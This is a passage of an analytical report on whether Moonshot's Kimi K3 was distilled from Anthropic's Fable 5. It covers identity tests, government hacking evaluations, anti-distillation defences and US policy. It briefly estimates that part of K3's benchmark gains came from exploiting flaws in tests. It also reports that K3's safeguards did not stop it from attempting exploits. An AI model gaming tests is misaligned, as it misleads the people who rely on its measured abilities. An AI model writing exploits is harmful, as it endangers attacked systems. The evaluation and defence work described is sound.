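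*On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, gives K3's reported training cutoff as early 2026, which suggests that Moonshot had collected most of the pre-training text months before Fable 5 existed. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator as claiming that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Nobody has verified that claim, and a developer can keep fine-tuning a model after evaluations begin.

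Xian's argument therefore refutes the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. It also limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to reinforcement learning, because a teacher model that grades a student's attempts has to be running at the time, and Fable 5 was off for more than half of the 37 days. Moonshot also had little time for new reinforcement learning after seeing Fable 5's answers.

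### What K3 calls itself

Suspicion arose almost as soon as Moonshot announced K3. The Insider describes a widely shared screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested this on 17 July by asking K3 ten times who it was, with no other instructions. K3 answered Kimi six times and Claude four times, while none of the six other models tested gave a wrong name. With only ten trials, the rate at which K3 calls itself Claude could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and a user whom Zvi quotes put it at one in ten.

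*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* summarises a more careful study by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the American research organisation Redwood Research. His comparison models, Qwen and GPT, never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. K3 did, but mostly in response to one wording of the question. When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, it produced dated version names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101.

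This is the most specific trace of Claude in K3. Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 cannot have learned to use them by imitating Claude's descriptions of itself. The names do appear in the technical record that Anthropic's service returns with each answer, and in a lot of public code that uses the service. K3 could have learned them from records that Moonshot saved or from ordinary web pages. The example also names Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The agencies list six Claude entries among Moonshot's teachers, including Fable 5 but not Opus 4.5.

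Moonshot's earlier models make it harder still to connect the name K3 gives itself to Fable 5. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5, one of 102 models tested, gave another model's name 39% of the time. In a larger survey of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, at least 95% of the wrong names that K2.5 and two versions of K2 gave were Claude. Moonshot released all three before Fable 5 came out.

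Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that K3 learned from Fable 5 as well as older Claude models, $O$ the hypothesis that it learned only from older ones, and $E$ the observation that it sometimes calls itself Claude. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid O)}.$$

K2.5 called itself Claude without any training data from Fable 5, and Moonshot may have reused old fine-tuning data for K3. $P(E\mid O)$ is therefore substantial. This puts the last fraction close to one, so the observation hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

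Self-identification is better evidence that a developer trained on some Claude text, but about 60% of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once. Claude itself has identified as Qwen when asked in Chinese and as DeepSeek when asked in Russian. For the typical model, wrong names make up under 1% of answers, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more informative. The survey found that the Olmo models consistently identify as ChatGPT and that Nvidia's Nemotron models identify as Qwen or ChatGPT. According to Lambert, both families did learn from other developers' models. A stable wrong name therefore probably reflects the training data, but it does not show whether that data came from false accounts or the public web, or whether the model gained any skill from it.

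The name is also easy to remove. When the researchers repeated their test on 20 July, K3 never claimed to be Claude in 40 attempts, and they suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A distiller could also replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data before training. A model that names itself correctly may therefore have learned as much from Claude as one that claims to be Claude.

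Many open-weight models used to call themselves ChatGPT, and some developers now train their models not to. This training may also cause the confusion, because a model that has learned not to say ChatGPT may name the next most familiar assistant instead. Greenblatt found that when K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a creator it should not claim, it named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic.

### Whether K3 behaves like Claude

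If K3 had been trained on a large amount of Claude's text, one might expect it to write like Claude. The researchers who asked K3 its name also counted verbal habits in its answers to questions meant to elicit lies.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| the word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
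| a long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3 is closer to GPT-5.2 on all three. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style, whereas the same instruction made GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, sound much more like Claude. Greenblatt found a similar mixture, with K3 describing its values in a way that resembled Claude's but reasoning, in its hidden text, more like OpenAI's reasoning models.

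Other observers, quoted by Zvi, saw more of Claude in K3. They say that K3, like Claude, tends to finish its reasoning with decisions about formatting and rates a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when the question concerns investing in Anthropic. The second habit is more interesting because a developer would have no reason to train it deliberately.

All of this is weak evidence about Fable 5. The researchers chose their verbal markers by hand and compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not Fable 5. Style is also a poor guide to skill, and a distiller can rewrite a teacher's phrasing before training. If Moonshot used Claude mainly to grade K3's attempts, K3 might have improved without picking up any of Claude's wording.

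Gavin Leech, whose estimate Zvi reproduces, guesses that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from Claude. Copying Claude's answers accounts for only 3 of those 15 percentage points. Another 5 come from data that Moonshot's own models wrote and a leading model graded, and 7 from having K3 write several answers and keeping those that such a model accepted. Leech attributes larger shares to tuning for benchmarks (25%) and exploiting flaws in the tests (20%). These are one person's guesses and aren't based on any published measurement, but they show how a developer could depend on Claude in ways that self-identification tests would miss.

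### The hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 soon after its announcement. Since the June order was reportedly about hacking, their results come closest to showing whether K3 had gained the restricted capability itself.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model is given 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and has to turn each into a working attack. The benchmark gives credit in stages, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step path to the attacker's goal that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

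| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3's failure to reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws is unlikely to be bad luck. If it had even a 7% chance on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about 5% of the time. The best American models succeed on almost half.

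The comparison calls for caution. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get weaker performance from them. They also ran only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests once the weights were public. The simulated network has no defenders and includes a path built for the attacker.

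In July, K3 had some of the capability but not the most dangerous part. It completed the network attack once, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a way in.

### Whether an uneven profile points to distillation

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming and very little hacking. A model trained on it would do well on general benchmarks and poorly on cyber ones, as K3 did.

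This is a reasonable prediction, but it also follows from other explanations. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, examined K3 in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) and thought its brittleness "smells" of tuning around popular benchmarks. K3 scores well on those benchmarks. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a score of 57 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, compared with 60 for Fable 5. A developer who trains hard for the tests in such indexes and neglects writing browser exploits would get K3's profile without any help from Claude.

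The missing-data explanation also does not easily account for K3's weakness in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 lags well behind the leading models there too, and suggests that both gaps could point to distillation. But in published experiments, training on text from a teacher model has worked best in mathematics, and Anthropic has no reason to block ordinary mathematical questions. If Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 broadly, K3 should have been less likely to fall behind in mathematics than in most other subjects.

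Moonshot's models had these weaknesses before Fable 5. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematical reasoning. K3's profile can therefore be explained without Fable 5. The result doesn't rule out distillation by Moonshot, because K2 Thinking may have learned from older Claude models.

Another objection is that hacking depends heavily on general skill with code. One tester whom Zvi quotes was puzzled by K3's poor hacking results because he expected a model that reasons well about code to find flaws in it too. If he is right, Fable 5's ordinary programming answers should have improved K3's hacking even though Fable 5 refused to hack. The low scores would then suggest either that Moonshot took little from Fable 5 or that K3 learned from the answers how to write programs but not how to reason deeply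 about them.

A clean comparison would need a Chinese model of similar strength that had learned nothing from American models. The US agencies accuse all the obvious candidates, including GLM-5.2, of distilling American models.

### Why the narrowing gap does not settle it

SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and K3 at 158. This 5-point gap is smaller than the 9 points SCSP estimated for November 2025. Several things changed between Moonshot's models, so the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the narrowing came from distillation. Developers can raise a score with a larger model, a better design, more reinforcement learning, training on a rival's text or training aimed at the benchmarks. Some of these make others more effective, so their separate contributions may not sum to the total gain.

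The size of the model is one obvious cause. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, notes that K3 is larger than the previous largest open model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot also claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of training compute as K2 did. One of the techniques behind this, Attention Residuals, changes how later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, it matched a standard design with 20% less compute, which is a factor of 1.25 and leaves another factor of 2 for everything else. Moonshot credits part of the total to "refined training and data recipes". A data recipe could include text from Claude, so the efficiency claim does not cleanly separate Moonshot's own work from distillation either.

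K3's knowledge of facts is better evidence of independent progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that K3 scored 46% on a test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers usually adds few facts, as the Shanghai experiment with o1 showed, so an increase of this size probably came from a larger base model and more pre-training.

Greenblatt tried to judge the base model separately, from how well K3 does arithmetic without writing out steps, a skill that is hard for a model to learn by copying another model's worked answers. He placed K3's pre-training about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. Zvi's median guess is that the model as a whole is six months behind. Taken at face value, the two guesses imply that training after the base model closed about two months of the gap, and distillation from Claude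 accounts for some part of that. Both numbers are rough and they measure different things, so the two-month figure is only a rough indication of scale.

A preliminary, unofficial score that Zvi cites also put K3 exactly where the Chinese trend on the Epoch index predicted. A large, sudden gain from Fable 5 should have put it above the trend. This is evidence that K3 does not owe an unusual amount to Fable 5, but it is little help in judging how much K3 owes to American models overall, because the trend may already include years of distillation from older ones. Zvi believes that distillation, probably largely from Fable 5, was part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has little commercial reason to defend Moonshot, also thought that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

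### What evidence would settle the case

The simplest evidence would be Anthropic's logs, from which it could publish the number of exchanges with Fable 5 that it traces to Moonshot, their dates, and the requests made in them. Many exchanges from 9 to 12 June would be a direct answer to Xian. If nearly all the exchanges took place in the second week of July, they could hardly have affected a model that Moonshot announced on 16 July.

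Logs would show that Moonshot collected answers, but not that it trained K3 on them. Since K3's weights are public, Anthropic could check this as well. It would take the answers $y_i$ that Fable 5 gave to the suspected accounts' prompts $x_i$, then have Fable 5 write new answers $y'_j$ to similar prompts $x'_j$ that those accounts never sent. It would then compare how probable K3 finds the two sets:

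$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{K3}}(y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_{\text{K3}}(y'_j\mid x'_j),$$

with each logarithm averaged over the tokens in the answer. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact text in the training set, so a clearly positive $D$ would suggest that K3 had seen the first set. Both sets come from Fable 5, so a general resemblance between K3 and Claude would largely cancel out. Anthropic should run the same comparison on a model from before June, to make sure that the first set is not simply easier to predict. A result near zero would not clear Moonshot, which could have rewritten the answers or used Fable 5 only as a grader.

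A provider can make later cases easier to prove by adding harmless oddities to the answers it gives suspicious accounts. Suppose it plants 20, and each has an independent 1% chance of appearing in an unrelated model. The chance that an unrelated model would show five or more of them is about one in 700,000.

It is harder to measure how much K3 gained from Fable 5's answers. The best experiment would start from a version of K3 saved before June and repeat the final training with and without those answers. This would cost far less than training the whole model twice, but only Moonshot can do it, and it has no obvious reason to. Anthropic could run a similar test by fine-tuning an older open-weight Kimi model on a few million of Fable 5's answers and measuring the improvement. If the older model gained only a point or two on the Epoch index, Fable 5 probably wouldn't account for most of K3's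 progress.

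## Whether the outflow can be stopped

To stop distillation, a provider has to make its answers worse for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because customers and distillers want nearly the same things from an answer. Someone who asks a model to repair a program wants a correct repair and a clear explanation, and a distiller wants the same in a training example. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) explains that distillation copies the mapping from prompts to answers, which is what customers pay for.

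### Changing or shortening the answers

Jiang tested nine ways of altering answers before they leave the provider. Qwen3-14B, standing in for the commercial teacher, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instructions. Jiang then fine-tuned one copy of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the original answers and nine other copies on altered versions.

Three defences had another model paraphrase the answers, with increasing freedom. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning and left only the result, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. For each defence, Jiang calculated two numbers from benchmark scores $S$:

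$$\text{DE} = \frac{S(\text{student trained on altered answers})}{S(\text{student trained on original answers})}, \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher's altered answers})}{S(\text{teacher's original answers})}.$$

Distillation effectiveness (DE) is close to 1 if the defence gives no protection. Distillation cost (DC) is the share of the teacher's score that honest customers lose. The table shows the strongest version of each defence.

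| Defence | Student: MATH-500 (%) | Student: HumanEval+, programming (%) | Student: MT-Bench, chat (out of 10) | Average loss for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |

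Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Paraphrasing had no effect because a reworded correct answer is still correct. Wrong answers hurt customers far more than the student. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's accuracy in mathematics fell by 23.5% and the student's by 1.8%. Most of the small differences in the table are probably noise, since chance moves a score on 500 problems by about two points either way.

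However, DE can make a defence look weaker than it is, because it ignores what the student could do before distillation. A better measure would be the share of the student's gain that survives:

$$\frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

If the student had scored 60% in mathematics before training, cutting answers at 512 tokens would have removed 44% of its gain, even though DE is 0.95. Jiang's student was already capable, so it may have learned little from the original answers that a defence could have prevented. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, and Jiang notes that defences might work better when the two are less alike.

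The result for removing reasoning is also less clear than it looks. This defence cut the teacher's own accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. But Jiang applied it after the teacher had finished writing, and deleting the working from a finished solution should not make the final answer wrong. The deletion probably also damaged or removed many final answers. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on faulty solutions, and real customers would lose much less accuracy than Jiang's figure suggests.

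OpenAI and Anthropic use a milder version of this defence by showing summaries instead of full reasoning traces, so customers still get a complete answer. This withholds the kind of text that produced the best results in published distillation experiments. But it protects only whatever advantage the American models' reasoning has over that of R1 and other open-weight models, which show their traces in full.

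Hiding the reasoning also seems to protect programming least, and the largest alleged campaigns targeted programming. Jiang suggests the protection is weaker because code already contains the logic of its solution. The programming test consists of short functions, and every version of the student model scored at least 89% on it. Hiding the reasoning might therefore still matter for planning a long software project.

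*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened its protection of reasoning traces in October 2026. The company stopped customers from editing conversation history and prevented its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic said these changes, together with account bans and usage limits, cut the volume of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

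Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that figure, and where the true value falls within the range matters a great deal. If all of the estimated 144 billion tokens in the alleged Alibaba campaign were reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 14 billion, more than three times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.4 billion, about a third of what DeepSeek used. That is still far more text than the 17,000 examples that taught Bespoke-32B to reason well in mathematics, so a cut of this size is more likely to stop a distiller from covering many subjects than from learning one.

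### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also have its model choose words that are nearly as good for the customer but bad for a student model to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this while the model is writing. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

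The provider first picks a task it wants to protect and measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on that task, where a higher loss means worse performance. For each token the teacher might write next, it would like to know how much $\ell$ would rise if the proxy trained on that token. One small training step changes the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ in the direction $\nabla \log p_P(y_t)$, so for a small step the rise in loss is proportional to

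$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p_P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big\rangle.$$

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same expression also gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, which makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider can therefore make a slightly worse copy of the proxy once, in advance, and compare the two copies at each position:

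$$\hat\Delta(y_t) = \frac{\log p_{P+\epsilon g}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}.$$

Tokens that the worse copy prefers have a positive $\hat\Delta$. The teacher then samples its next token from

$$\tilde p(y_t) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y_t)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the ordinary sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

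The adjustment has the most effect where the teacher gives several tokens similar probabilities. Suppose $\tau=1$ and the adjustment favours one of two tokens by 1. If the teacher gave each token 50%, the favoured token now gets 73%. If the teacher gave the other token 99.9%, that token still gets 99.7%. Much of the answer therefore stays the same, and the harmful choices occur mainly where several wordings would have been acceptable.

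Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher, another Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. They compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its text more random. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%, while the teacher still scored 70% with antidistillation sampling. The proxy and student came from different model families, so the provider does not need to guess the student's design exactly.

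A provider could in principle choose $\ell$ to protect a specific restricted skill, such as writing exploits, and leave other subjects unaffected. However, the experiments covered only school and competition mathematics with small models. A provider would be unlikely to accept a drop to 70% accuracy in easy mathematics for all its customers. It might use the method only on accounts it already suspects, but then the protection depends on finding those accounts.

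Whether such a defence works also depends on what the distiller can do. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test has to state the distiller's budgets for requests and for prompts, and what they call the interface profile. The profile covers the inputs a customer controls, the processing the provider applies, and the outputs it returns. Computing on the distiller's own machines should not count against a budget because the provider cannot limit it. Most published tests, including Jiang's, assume a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. A government that accepted such a test as proof of compliance could wrongly believe a capability was secure.

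### Watermarks

A watermark could help a provider prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In the design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), which Jiang cites, a secret rule divides the vocabulary at each position into favoured and other tokens, and the model picks favoured ones slightly more often, which readers don't notice. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference, and the provider can look for it by counting favoured tokens in the student's output.

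If the rule favours half the vocabulary, an unrelated model should write about $n/2$ favoured tokens out of $n$. For a model that writes a share $s$ of them, the number of standard deviations above chance is

$$z = \frac{sn - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2} = (2s-1)\sqrt{n}.$$

A student that writes 51% favoured tokens reaches $z=4$ after 40,000 tokens. An unrelated model would reach that score by chance in about one of every 30,000 tests. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which is not quite true, but the provider can compensate by collecting more text. If the student's weights are open, the provider can generate as much text as it likes.

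Jiang did not test watermarks, and the 51% is only an illustration. How strongly a student inherits the preference depends on how much of its training text carried the watermark. A positive result would also not show how the student's developer obtained the text, because watermarked answers that people post online end up in ordinary web crawls. Watermarks would therefore be most useful as evidence for a court or a sanctions office when combined with account records.

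### Checks on accounts

Altering every answer penalises every customer, so providers mostly try to identify distillers and treat them differently. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the warning signs listed in the September advisory include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks. They also suggest that providers give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or route them to weaker models, without telling them.

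Anthropic's October measures included a two-stage detector for bulk extraction, which the company said wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with ten million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. If a provider also correctly flagged 30,000 distillers' accounts, up to a quarter of all the accounts it flagged would belong to honest customers.

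Account bans have not been an effective deterrent. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), replacement accounts appeared within hours of Anthropic's bans, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic has since tried to make attempts more expensive by charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. This should discourage bulk collection, but a few million dollars is a small expense for a large developer that badly wants the data.

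Providers also cannot see what honest customers later do with the answers they receive. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought conversation logs from third-party services whose users were legitimate. No check on behaviour would catch those users, because they were writing software or asking for advice. The buyer cannot choose the prompts, but logs from a busy programming service would contain many long, realistic tasks, which are expensive to write from scratch. And providers cannot recall answers that people have posted on the web, where any developer's crawler may find them.

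### Terms, shared warnings and sanctions

Terms of use give a provider grounds to close an account, but they do much less against a developer in another country. A contract binds only the people who accept it, and a developer who buys text from someone else may not have accepted it. Just Security notes that American prosecutors could bring criminal charges over the false credentials, but would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China. Whether a model's answers count as trade secrets is unsettled. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

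Providers can detect distillation more effectively by sharing what they find. A distiller blocked by one company can move to another, so Anthropic has urged other model providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a channel for sharing warnings. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would allow more sharing of this kind. Providers still cannot detect resold conversations by sharing warnings if those conversations looked normal to all of them.

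The US government's main threat is to use the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods and technology without a licence. On 23 July 2026, the day after the White House accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to The Straits Times. The legal threshold for a listing is fairly low, since officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests.

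Just Security argues that the US government should penalise distillers in stages, because under technical defences alone they can expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. The government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then create a dedicated sanctions programme that could cut the companies off from American cloud computing and penalise individual executives and resellers. If they still did not stop, the government would block their assets and ban all their dealings with Americans. At each stage, it would tell the companies what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

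This argument about incentives is reasonable, but one case suggests that a listing alone changes little. The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By mid-2026, according to the September advisory, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A listing restricts what a company can buy from exporters but does not stop it from collecting text. Z.AI also had no particular reason to stop distilling, since the government had listed it for something else. A sanction imposed for distillation, with clear conditions for lifting it, might work better.

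The US government has so far held off on blacklisting. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration had not acted because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found no Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October.

On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited a risk of chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, and Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The listing therefore does not carry out Bessent's threat, although it affects Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest known distillation campaign.

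### Congress and the talks with China

The main bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. It would require the government to assess what it calls model extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

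The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but objects that it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Since companies write those terms and can change them, a sanctions law built on them would let a private company partly decide which foreign conduct the government should punish. A definition based on false identities and organised bulk collection would be narrower and closer to what the accusers complain about.

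A more modest proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting them. The bill was introduced on 22 October, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so new committee leaders would decide whether to revive the bills.

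Chip controls have moved faster. The Commerce Department announced its limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three further bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. These measures make it harder to train and run a student model, but they do not reduce the flow of text.

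China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures over distillation in September and threatened them again after the November chip rule, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. According to Just Security, retaliation against American AI companies would do little because they sell so little in China, but export controls on critical minerals are a greater concern because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. This vulnerability gives the administration a practical reason to prefer threats over listings.

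The APEC meeting produced no reported agreement on distillation. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would contain or when the countries would negotiate them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Such guardrails could eventually cover distillation, but the two governments would first have to agree on which distillation counts as theft.

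### The price of closing access

The surest way for a provider to reduce the outflow is to let fewer people use the model, but this can do serious harm. Under the June licence order, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to two models along with everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that even its narrower October measures reduced its revenue, disrupted legitimate users and required a good deal of engineering work.

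A government could limit the damage by restricting only the dangerous capability. A model that writes working exploits for a few vetted companies produces little text for anyone to collect, and most customers would not miss it. But this protects only the answers that directly contain the skill. If a student model can improve at hacking by learning from ordinary programming answers, the government would also have to restrict programming, one of the main things foreign customers buy. The case for broad restrictions therefore depends on how much learning general skills improves dangerous ones, and there is still little evidence on that.

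Defences against distillation would also hinder outside researchers. Full reasoning traces help them check how a model reached an answer and whether it considered doing something harmful, and a summary may omit the relevant reasoning. Their work can also look like distillation, since an evaluator may send thousands of similar automated prompts on one narrow skill overnight. If the provider then quietly switches that evaluator to a weaker model, the published results will describe the wrong system and may make the real one seem safer than it is. To address this problem, the September advisory asks providers to tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators when they change a model. Providers therefore need to know who the researchers are, which is easy for an established institute but much harder for an independent researcher abroad.

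## How distilled capabilities return through open weights

When a developer publishes a model that it has distilled, companies in the teacher model's country may download it. The best-documented case runs from Anthropic's Claude to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and from there to an American open-weight model called Inkling. Inkling's maker announced Kimi's contribution, but Claude's contribution to Kimi K2.5 remains an allegation.

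### From Claude to Kimi to Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. According to its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company pre-trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, "including Kimi K2.5", but has not named the others.

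| Link | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's answers to Moonshot | Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges | logs that outsiders can check |
| Those answers to Kimi K2.5 | K2.5 often calls itself Claude | dates for the exchanges, and any account of K2.5's teachers |
| Kimi K2.5 to Inkling | its maker's own statement | the number of examples and Kimi's share of them |
| Inkling to Inkling-Small | a published description of the training | how much the smaller model gained from it |

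Moonshot says in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), that it published the post-trained versions of the model. Anyone who downloads them, in any country, gets whatever skills Moonshot added after pre-training, wherever the data came from. NVIDIA, which offers the model to developers, lists the labelling of the model's training data as "undisclosed".

This chain did not carry a capability the US government had restricted. Moonshot's K2.5 came out months before Fable 5 existed, when Americans needed no licence to use or share any Claude model K2.5 could have learned from. The case shows how a restricted skill could return, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

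Thinking Machines also describes Inkling as a model it trained "from scratch". This is accurate, because the company started with its own untrained weights rather than Moonshot's. But a model trained this way can still learn from text generated by a Chinese model, so a buyer who wants to avoid Chinese models needs to ask where both the weights and the training text came from.

A buyer would not learn about Kimi from the model's formal documents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the training data only as public, acquired from third parties, or "synthetically generated or augmented". Its *Training Data Documentation* adds that the company generates synthetic data, again without naming a teacher. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The company voluntarily disclosed the connection in its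 announcement. A less forthcoming developer could have published the same documents and never mentioned Kimi.

### How much Inkling owes to Kimi

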